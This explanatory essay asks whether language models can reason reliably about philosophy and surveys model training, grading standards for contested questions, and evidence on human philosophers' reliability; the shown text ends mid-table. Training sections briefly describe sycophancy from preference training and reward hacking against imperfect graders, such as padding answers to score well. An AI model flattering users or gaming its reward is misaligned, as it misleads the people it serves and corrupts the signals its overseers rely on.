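# Can Language Models Do Philosophy, and Would Correct Answers Make Them More Reliable Than Humans?

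## What it means for a language model to do philosophy

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. ChatGPT runs on language models. People use them to write code, solve mathematics problems, and ask whether eating meat is wrong or whether anyone has free will.

One claim about that last use has two parts: a capable language model could reason reliably about philosophical questions, and a model that answered them correctly would be more reliable than people are. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends something close to both in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The blogger thinks there is maybe a 60% chance that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that systems that fall short of this would probably still get closer to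 the right answers than humans do. Someone could accept the first part of the claim without the second, since a model might do competent philosophy and still be no better a guide than a good human philosopher.

### How developers make a language model

The work starts with predicting text, a stage that the field calls pretraining. Developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this probability as

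$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

A trained model given "To be or not to" might put the highest probability on "be" as the next word. Training a model to make such predictions over trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly.

Those trillions of words of training text include plenty of philosophy, and plenty of it is bad. A base model given the opening of a confused student essay will most likely continue it in the same confused way. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) expect stronger base models to have greater philosophical ability, roughly because the training text also contains good philosophy, but they add that drawing this ability out may take some effort.

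The next stage is training on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early predecessor of today's chatbots. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to users' requests and then ranked different outputs from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer. The researchers then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The researchers acknowledged that these preferences came from a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

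An answer that people like may not be correct, so training a model to give answers people like can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model could judge arguments worse than a weaker one if its developers trained it harder to appease people. They also worry that safety training could make a model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers need to do.

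A more recent kind of training uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, so that no human has to rate anything. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did it. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. In mathematics it had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a simple rule compared that answer with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler tested the code against prepared cases. Each attempt then received a score relative to the other attempts at the same question:

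$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (the real system also gave credit for formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones.

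The researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but did not otherwise constrain that reasoning. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew much longer. Researchers call a model trained this way a reasoning model. Progress since then has been quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

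### Why the last step is hard for philosophy

That formula depends on $r$, which someone or something has to supply. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely matches real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. A competition problem with an answer key has nearly all of these properties.

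Philosophy mostly fails to meet the requirement of agreement. Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" if it has no realistically accessible ground truth (an independently established right answer) and no widely accepted method of settling it, though people can still make progress by debating arguments. A question can be unsolved without being conceptual. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it, whereas philosophers don't agree on what would settle the question of free will.

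The speed of human grading is also a problem. When Cooper and colleagues rated short criticisms of philosophical positions by hand, each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes. The DeepSeek run that produced the AIME result had 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million graded answers. At ten minutes each, a philosopher working 2,000 hours a year would need more than four centuries to grade them.

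Some parts of philosophy can be checked automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes formal logic among the domains where this is possible, since a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. But it can't confirm that the premises are true, and philosophical disputes are usually about the premises.

Developers need a substitute grader for everything else. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys one popular option, the rubric, which divides quality into explicit criteria that a grader can apply one at a time. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns that non-experts' preferences cannot certify expert work, and that training hard against an imperfect grader invites reward hacking, where outputs get high scores without being good. Long-winded answers are the classic example. Because of this risk, Guo and colleagues used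 no learned reward model for their reasoning tasks. When they trained the final DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

It is unclear how tight this limit is for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. If so, graders could reward work better than their own. Developers might also hope that skill at questions with checkable answers carries over to philosophy by itself, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models it carried over only partly to open-ended conversation.

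### Five kinds of philosophical work

"Doing philosophy" covers at least five tasks, and a model could be good at some and bad at others. An old puzzle about personal identity involves all five. A machine scans every atom of a woman called Anna, destroys her body, and assembles a perfect copy in another city. The copy has Anna's memories and plans. Is the copy Anna?

A student might begin by asking what others have argued. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), held that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, the important question for Anna is whether someone will be psychologically continuous with her, not whether that person is *her*. A summary that says Parfit proves the copy is Anna is wrong, and anyone with the book can show that.

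Working out what a theory implies is a different task. According to one theory, a later person is Anna if and only if that person's memories and character continue hers. If the machine builds two copies that both meet this condition, the theory implies that each copy is Anna. Two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other, so the first copy must also be the second copy. That is false, because they are standing in different rooms. The theory needs a repair, perhaps a clause that only one person may continue Anna at a time. Someone who thinks the theory is silly can still follow every step, and a proof checker could confirm the logic once someone had formalized it.

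Philosophy also involves judging arguments. One critic objects that the copy consists of different atoms. As it stands, this objection is weak, because living bodies replace their atoms all the time and hardly anyone concludes that they have died. Another critic objects that no such machine exists, which is true but irrelevant. The two-copies objection is strong against the simple theory but much weaker against a version that already includes the repair, so the quality of an objection depends on the theory it targets. Cooper and colleagues think that such judgements, made in context, are less contentious than judgements about who is right in the end.

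A model might also produce a new argument, such as a case where two theories have different implications despite agreeing on all the familiar cases. The two-copies case wouldn't count, since Bernard Williams raised the problem of duplicates in the 1950s. This task attracts the most doubt. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, Noichl wrote that the language models of the time could already help to organise the philosophical literature, but doubted that similar systems would independently write philosophy creative enough to interest philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models' answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates. The two opinions are compatible, since most undergraduates don't produce new philosophy.

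Finally, the verdict is the position someone ends up taking: the copy is Anna, it isn't Anna, or there is no fact of the matter. Philosophers have defended all three, and there is no agreed answer to check them against.

Whether a model understands Parfit, or is conscious, is a separate dispute. Millière and Buckner describe some accounts of reasoning that require beliefs, and less demanding ones that a language model might meet. Tests of philosophical work score the text, so a grader can compare a summary of Parfit with Parfit's book, or look for the gap in an argument, without taking a side.

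### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

Accuracy is the share of right answers on a given set of questions. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Suppose two advisers, Ruth and Omar, answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and say how sure they are.

| Adviser | Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 50 | 45 |
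| Ruth | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Omar | 95% | 100 | 70 |

Ruth and Omar each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, so they are equally accurate. Ruth is also perfectly calibrated. When she claims 90% confidence, she is right 90% of the time, and when she is guessing, she says so. Omar claims 95% confidence in every answer. A listener can act on Ruth's confident answers and look elsewhere for the rest, but can't tell from Omar's stated confidence which 30 of his answers are wrong.

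Reliability is the tendency to be right across a stated range of questions, wordings and occasions. Suppose Omar answers the same 100 questions next week, reworded, and ten of his right answers turn wrong while ten of his wrong ones turn right. His accuracy is still 70%, but he was right both times on only 60 questions, which a single test would not have revealed. Language models have this problem to a marked degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they sometimes produce inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that superficial changes in a task's phrasing can make performance collapse.

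Calibration is harder to measure for a model than for Omar. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that all three usual ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable. If researchers ask the model for a figure, randomness in text generation affects the answer. If they count how often repeated runs agree, the result depends on settings the user controls. The model's internal probabilities apply to strings of tokens, whereas researchers want its degree of confidence in a claim. Conceptual questions add a more basic obstacle, because nobody can fill in the "right answers" column of the table.

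High accuracy can also be misleading. A model can score well by recall if its training data contains the test questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. Contamination is a serious problem for philosophy because many textbooks and web pages discuss its famous thought experiments, usually with the standard objections. A good answer about Anna and her copies may therefore show only that the model's training data covered the topic.

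### Two senses of "more reliable"

Calling a model more reliable than people might mean that it is right more often. Testing that requires a human baseline, which is the performance of specified people on the same task. It matters a great deal whether those people are ethics professors or members of the public.

It might also mean that the model is more dependable in its conduct. A dependable adviser gives the same answer even to someone who will hate it, doesn't invent quotations, and follows its own advice when it acts. A model can answer questions accurately without being dependable in this way. Suppose someone had the answer key to 100 ethics questions, and a model got 95 right while philosophers averaged 80. If the model then agreed with a user who insisted that a bad argument was brilliant, it would be a poor adviser to that user despite its higher score. People can also know the right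 answers and fail to act on them, as when a lecturer teaches a flawless course on honesty but cheats on their taxes.

Bentham's Bulldog moves rather quickly from one sense to the other. The blogger thinks that if models merely came to resemble extremely sharp philosophers, better than the best humans at forming objections and distilling claims, this should be enough to get level-headed AI decision-makers who are "morally motivated". Sharpness might well lead to better answers, but it is not evidence of moral motivation. To find out whether models are morally motivated, someone would have to look at what they do.

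## How an answer can be more correct when no truth is settled

Philosophers haven't settled whether people have free will, but philosophy teachers grade essays on the question every year and often agree that one essay is better than another. Misquoting an opponent, for example, makes an essay worse whichever side is right. For a question like this, "more correct" means better by standards such as accurate quotation.

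A careful grader looks mostly for validity, consistency, fidelity to sources, a reply to the strongest objection, and honesty about uncertainty. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every act has a cause, nothing with a cause is free, so no act is free" is valid even if a reader rejects both premises. An answer is consistent if all its claims could be true together. A writer can argue validly throughout and still be inconsistent, by proving one thing on page two and its opposite on page nine. An answer is faithful to its sources if, for example, Hume wrote whatever it attributes to him. A writer who admits that an objection has no good reply and then claims to be certain is not being honest about uncertainty, even though nobody can compute the writer's calibration.

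The remaining standard is fit with considered judgements, which takes longer to explain.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described the method behind this standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the result. For example, most people in that position would judge it wrong to frame an innocent man for murder.

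A philosopher then looks for principles that explain such judgements. Suppose she tries the principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. This explains many of her judgements, but it implies that a sheriff should frame an innocent man if doing so would prevent a deadly riot. She can change the principle, or keep it and give up her judgement that framing him is wrong. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree.

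In the narrow version of the method, she only makes small corrections to the opinions she started with. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and she may revise any of her judgements. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete the wide version.

The wide version risks being circular. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and supports this with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If his only reason for accepting the theory about responsibility is his original conviction, the theories add no support for that conviction. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements they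 are meant to back up.

Philosophers also use reflective equilibrium outside ethics. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* mentions logic and theoretical philosophy, and describes the method as an account of justification rather than truth. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), distinguishes three uses of the term: a state of someone's beliefs, a method, and a theory of what justifies beliefs. A grader can look for the state in a finished answer without accepting the theory. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, responds to the complaint that reflective equilibrium is vague with a formal model in which an agent's commitments and the theory that systematizes them are separate components.

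### A ranking with gaps

Call a standard admissible if people on both sides of a question could accept it before agreeing on the answer. "Agrees with Kant" is not admissible. If $S$ is the set of admissible standards, then answer $A$ is more correct than answer $B$ when

$$A \succ B \iff \big(\forall s \in S:\ A \succeq_s B\big)\ \text{and}\ \big(\exists s \in S:\ A \succ_s B\big)$$

$A$ is more correct than $B$ when it does at least as well as $B$ on every standard and better on at least one. If $A$ is more correct than $B$, and $B$ is more correct than $C$, then $A$ is more correct than $C$. But the rule gives only a partial order, because it doesn't rank two answers when each does better than the other on some standard.

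Suppose four students answer the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

Ines says that an act can be both determined and free. On her account, people act freely when they act on desires they endorse and nobody forces them, and a determined act can meet both conditions. She considers a man who endorses his desires but only has them because a neuroscientist secretly implanted them. He seems unfree, so she adds a clause excluding implanted desires. She is fairly confident in her view, though she admits that she can't fully explain why the neuroscientist matters, given that under determinism the distant past fixes everyone's desires.

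Tomas, who is also fairly confident, says that free will and determinism are incompatible. He uses an argument from Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the distant past. We have no say over either, or over what follows from things we have no say over, so we have no say over our acts. Tomas considers David Lewis's reply that people can be able to do something that would have required slightly different laws, without being able to break a law. He answers that this isn't the kind of ability that free choice needs. He concedes that his view has an awkward consequence. If physicists proved determinism tomorrow, it would turn out that a man who spent months planning a fraud had not acted freely and didn't deserve blame.

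Mona copies Tomas's main argument but credits it to Harry Frankfurt, mentions no critics, and says the matter is closed. Frankfurt's best-known paper on the subject, from 1969, argued that people can be responsible for an act even if they couldn't have done otherwise, which doesn't support Mona's side.

Pete also says that the two are incompatible, because he mistakenly thinks determinism means that the same things will happen whatever anyone does. Even if the past made it inevitable that a driver would brake, her braking can still save a child. Pete then contradicts himself by saying that nobody can choose anything and that readers should therefore choose to stop blaming one another. He also credits Frankfurt, ignores objections, and is certain of his conclusion.

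A grader might mark them like this:

| Standard | Ines | Tomas | Mona | Pete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Consistency | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Fidelity to sources | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Reply to strongest objection | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Fit with considered judgements | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Honest uncertainty | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

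Ines and Tomas both rank above Mona, and Mona ranks above Pete. This ranking doesn't depend on their verdicts, since Tomas ranks above Mona even though they reach the same one. Ines and Tomas can't be ranked against each other, because he handles the strongest objection better and her view fits better with what people think about the fraudster.

This doesn't make them equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to Tomas's essay, such as a fairer paraphrase of Lewis, would put him ahead. It wouldn't, because Ines would still do better on considered judgements.

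The rule also leaves some answers unranked that most graders would rank easily. Suppose a fifth student copied Ines's account, misquoted everyone and ignored the neuroscientist. Most graders would put Tomas well above this student, but the rule doesn't, because the copied account still fits better with judgements about the fraudster. Graders can rank such answers by giving each a single number, as Cooper and colleagues did with critiques of philosophical positions. But they then have to decide, at least implicitly, how many misquotations are as bad as one awkward consequence, and people who weigh these differently will get different totals.

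### Realism and closeness to the truth

Philosophers disagree about what Ines's advantage over Mona consists of. A realist thinks that there is a fact about free will that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and that better answers tend to be nearer to it. This requires some sense in which one false theory can be nearer to the truth than another. The idea is easy to see with numbers, since there are eight planets and "nine planets" is closer than "nine billion planets", although both are false.

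Defining closeness to the truth for theories in general is much harder, as the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates. In the 1960s Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both false, and $A$ has a true consequence $t$ that $B$ lacks. Since $A$ is false, it has some false consequence $f$, so it also implies "$f$ and $t$", which is a false consequence that $B$ lacks. Now suppose instead that $B$ has a false consequence $g$ that $A$ lacks. Then $B$ also implies "if $f$ then $g$", which is true because $f$ is false. $A$ can't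 imply this conditional without also implying $g$, so $A$ lacks a true consequence that $B$ has.

Risto Hilpinen instead compared theories by the ways the world could be if they were true. He looked at how much the closest of these possibilities resembles the actual world, and how much the furthest does. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. This rule has the same form as the one for ranking the students, and it also leaves some pairs unranked. Oddly, it never places a false theory closer to the truth than a true statement, even an empty one. For example, a detailed theory with one small mistake could never rank above "Free will is either compatible with determinism or it isn't."

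Tichý suggested counting errors. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" makes one error and "cold, dry and still" makes three. Miller objected that the count depends on vocabulary. We could call weather "minnesotan" when it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" when it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. "Cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, minnesotan and arizonan", which makes one error, while "cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", which makes three. Realists can reply that "rainy" describes a real feature of the world and "minnesotan" doesn't. That reply is plausible for weather but harder to apply to free will, where Ines thinks in terms of endorsed desires and Tomas in terms of what people have a say over.

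Even with a good measure of closeness, nobody can apply it directly without knowing the truth. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed estimating it from the evidence. Number the possibilities 1 to $n$. Let $p_i$ be the probability of possibility $i$ in light of the evidence, and let $c_i(A)$ be how close $A$ would be to the truth if possibility $i$ were the true one. The expected closeness of $A$ is then

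$$p_1\,c_1(A) + p_2\,c_2(A) + \dots + p_n\,c_n(A)$$

Suppose an astronomer thinks it 70% likely that there are eight planets and 30% likely that there are nine. If error is the distance from the true number, a guess of eight has an expected error of 0.3, a guess of nine has 0.7, and a guess of twenty has 11.7. The astronomer can therefore dismiss twenty without knowing the right number. For free will, the probabilities would have to come from philosophical arguments, which graders assess by the six standards. On a realist view, then, doing well on the standards is evidence that an answer is near the truth, but not a guarantee.

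### Correctness without an independent fact

Constructivists reject realism, at least for judgements about what people ought to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* defines constructivism as the view that what we believe, desire or choose determines whether such judgements are correct. Most constructivists add conditions on the reasoning involved. For T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Christine Korsgaard says realists think a procedure for answering moral questions is correct because it tracks independent moral facts, while she thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

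If correct reasoning makes an answer correct, then consistency and a willingness to meet objections are part of correctness as well as signs of it. Scanlon himself doubts that constructivism can explain everything. A constructivist procedure needs some judgements about reasons as inputs, so it can't produce all the truths about reasons. Constructivism also fits some parts of the free will question better than others. It is natural to think that correct reasoning settles whether the fraudster deserves blame, but less natural to think it settles whether the past fixed what he did. Some philosophers do extend the idea that far. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaphysics* covers views on which we in some way construct parts of what metaphysicians study.

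Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism starts from the idea that "Stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude, roughly "Stealing: boo!" Blackburn then tries to show that people who accept this can still talk about moral truth and moral mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* illustrates a problem for this view with the sentence "If stealing is wrong, then so is borrowing without permission." Someone can say this without disapproving of stealing, so it is hard to see which attitude the first half expresses. Blackburn's slow response is to build a logic for attitudes, one kind of sentence at a time. His fast response is to establish first that moral sentences can be true or false, after which the conditional poses no special problem.

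A minimalist about truth thinks that calling a claim true adds nothing to asserting it. According to *Minimalism and quasi-realism*, minimalists never have a problem with the conditional, so their theory is simpler than Blackburn's. On a minimalist view, someone who says that Ines's answer is nearer the truth than Pete's still has to give reasons about free will and responsibility, because the word "truth" doesn't supply any.

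Quasi-realists explain error as instability. To worry that I am wrong about the fraudster is to worry that I would change my mind if I were better informed or more coherent. A more correct answer would then be one that survives more of these improvements, and Mona would no longer stand by her essay if she read Frankfurt. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan found a gap in this account. Some mistakes might be so deep that no improvement would remove them. On the quasi-realist account, I can suppose that other people make such mistakes but not that I do, because I am wrong only if improvement would change my mind. Philosophers still argue over whether quasi-realists can repair this.

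In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein called philosophy an activity that makes thoughts clear, and denied that its results were philosophical propositions. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he compared philosophical methods to therapies and wanted philosophical problems to disappear completely. A Wittgensteinian might ask how people ordinarily use the word "free". When a court asks whether a widow signed a contract of her own free will, it needs to find out whether someone threatened or tricked her, not whether determinism is true. Perhaps the puzzle about free will arises only when philosophers take phrases like "could have done otherwise" out of settings like this one, where everyone knows how to use them.

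On this view, a more correct answer removes more confusion. Ines and Tomas could both score badly, because each defends a thesis where a Wittgensteinian would want to show that the question rests on a confusion. Pete would still come last, since he adds a new confusion about what determinism means. Ines and Tomas could reply that their puzzle remains after a careful look at the courtroom, because we can ask both whether the widow was free from threats and whether anyone is ever free from the past.

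### Coherence and bad starting points

Critics of reflective equilibrium worry that it rewards only coherence. Richard Brandt objected that how strongly a person holds an initial belief doesn't show how credible it is, so making such beliefs consistent might produce only a coherent fiction. Bentham's Bulldog similarly worries that careful reflection might make an AI's beliefs consistent but leave them wrong because its starting points were mistaken.

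The objection is weakest when it claims that the standards reward polish. A fluent essay with an invented quotation still fails on fidelity, and a smooth argument with a missing premise still fails on validity. Good prose does sometimes fool graders, but when it does, they have misapplied the standards.

Bad starting points are a more serious problem. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to maximize suffering and whose beliefs and aims fit together perfectly. Suppose he writes a valid and consistent essay on ethics, in which he represents his sources accurately, admits his doubts, and replies to every objection. If the grader measures fit against Caligula's own judgements, he gets full marks, and an equally careful essay by a decent person won't rank above his. If the grader instead uses the judgements that most calm and informed people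 share, Caligula does worse on fit and no better on the other standards, so the decent person's essay ranks higher. But this result depends on trusting our judgements over Caligula's, which he would object to.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that wide equilibrium requires people to face arguments they didn't start with, and that some have changed their whole outlook that way. They also compare Caligula to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who can follow every laboratory procedure and still reach silly conclusions. We don't usually blame the procedures for those conclusions. Scanlon adds that someone can search conscientiously for equilibrium without being justified in accepting the principles they reach.

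The comparison with the scientist is limited, because an experiment can contradict a creationist in front of his colleagues, but it's unclear what could do the same to Caligula. Korsgaard thinks valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity, so Caligula must have made a mistake in his reasoning. Street thinks he could have reasoned without mistakes and would still have reasons to make people suffer. If she is right, we can use the standards to expose carelessness and evasion, but not a wrong starting point that someone holds consistently.

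### Disputes about the standards

The choice of standards is itself a philosophical question, and philosophers dispute even the least controversial ones. Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true, so he wouldn't always require consistency. Peter Singer distrusts many considered judgements. People tend to think it worse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills someone else. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors could kill by pushing and evolved an emotional response to it, which he considers morally irrelevant.

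These disputes can affect how the four students rank. If a grader who shares Singer's distrust deletes the row for considered judgements from the table, Tomas ranks above Ines, because he did better on the strongest objection and they tied on everything else. The other rankings stay the same.

Suppose $A$ ranks above $B$ on some set of standards. Adding a standard on which $B$ does better can at most leave the pair unranked, and removing standards can at most produce a tie. To put $B$ on top, someone would have to remove every standard on which $A$ was better and add one on which $B$ is better. For Mona to outrank Tomas, a grader would have to drop accurate attribution, replies to objections and honest confidence as standards, and then add one on which Mona does better. Disputes about standards can therefore change the ranking of close competitors fairly easily, but they rarely put a bad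 answer above a good one.

Reflective equilibrium could also help to choose the standards, but Singer finds this suspicious. Defenders of the wide version can add any criticism of the method to the considerations they weigh, so Singer calls the method "close to vacuous". Scanlon agrees that it can accommodate a great deal, but replies that it still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified, or excluding one, before the process begins.

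In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis argues that philosophy lacks definitions robust enough to tell success from failure, and proposes new standards for conceptual schemes, which should be compact, accurate and comprehensive. The old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston fails these criteria, because its defenders had to give phlogiston positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals. But Ruthenis's idea of accuracy relies on predictions, and it is hard to say what Ines and Tomas would predict differently.

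The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes an experiment for choosing between standards and credits the idea to Carl Shulman. Developers would build AI systems that give different weights to intuitions, simplicity and other virtues, and see which systems do best on questions with checkable answers. The blogger concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions might not be the best way to reason about morality, where being right may depend on having the right intuitions to begin with.

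## How reliable human philosophers are

Ines and Tomas, the two careful students, reached opposite conclusions about free will, and professional philosophers disagree about it too. In October 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey. The group included 6,112 regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and 1,573 philosophers who worked elsewhere but had published in English. About 23% of those invited (1,785 people) completed the survey. Each answered 50 to 100 multiple-choice questions, and could accept a view, lean toward it, or give some other answer.

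| Question | Most popular view | Rival views | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world we can know about? | Yes, 80% | Idealism 7%, scepticism 5% | 10% |
| Is there a god? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% | 14% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% | 12% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59% | Yes, but it isn't compatible, 19%; no, 11% | 11% |
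| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% | 16% |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No, 42% | Yes, 38% | 20% |
| Does someone survive a teletransporter that rebuilds them from new matter? | No, 40% | Yes, 35% | 25% |

The last question is Anna's case, and neither verdict on it has a majority.

The respondents weren't fully representative. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology, for example, made up about one and a half times their proper share. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialism and gender, few results changed by more than three percentage points. They acknowledge that their questions favour the English-speaking, analytic tradition.

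### A ceiling on average accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate a group can be, even if nobody knows who is right. Take a question with two answers, exactly one of which is true, and let $q$ be the share of people who hold the first. If the first answer is true, the group's average accuracy is $q$. If the second is true, it is $1-q$. Either way,

$$\text{average accuracy} \le \max(q,\ 1-q)$$

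In the survey, 1,067 philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 449 accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. Realists were therefore 70.4% of those who took a side, so the average accuracy of that group on this question is either 70.4% or 29.6%, depending on whether realism is true. If the 202 people who gave other answers are counted as wrong, the highest possible accuracy is 62.1%.

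The same calculation works for several questions at once. Among philosophers who took a side, the larger camp had 78.0% on god, 70.4% on moral realism, 61.8% on the mind, 53.2% on the teletransporter and 52.2% on abstract objects. If the larger camp is right on all five, philosophers' average accuracy is 63.1%; otherwise it is lower. Anyone who got four of the five right would score 80% and beat the average philosopher, whichever answers are true, although nobody could confirm their score.

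The derivation assumes that there is a fact about which answer is true. Most anti-realists can accept this, because "There are no moral facts" is itself a claim about morality that they can think is true. A Wittgensteinian who thinks the whole dispute is a muddle would reject the assumption, and on that view there is no accuracy to put an upper limit on. The derivation also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. If two philosophers mean different things by "moral realism", one can accept it and the other reject it without either making a mistake.

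The ceiling applies to the average, so some philosophers could still be right about nearly everything. It also doesn't measure how well anyone argues.

### Order and wording

A single survey can't show whether the same philosopher would answer differently on another day, or after reading something else first. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested the effect of what is read first by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair was the two trolley cases that Singer discusses, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it so that it kills one person instead, and in Push, someone can shove a person into its path.

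In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that 54% of philosophers rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they read Switch first, compared with 73% when they read Push first. Among those with PhDs in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. The order effects were about the same size in philosophers and non-philosophers, and they also appeared in other pairs of scenarios, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

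The order probably matters because people hold firmer opinions about Push than about Switch. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match, while people who have already approved of Switch usually still condemn Push.

A 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to variants of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Some participants saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path, so nobody has to touch anyone.

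On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change in reading order. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch equivalent, compared with 45% when Push came first. The size of the order effect did not differ reliably between philosophers and other participants. In one analysis, the effect was slightly smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

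The researchers also tested wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same sort of choice described by how many people would die. For the first such scenario that each person read, the shares choosing the gamble were:

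| Group | Wording in deaths | Wording in lives saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Non-philosophers | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

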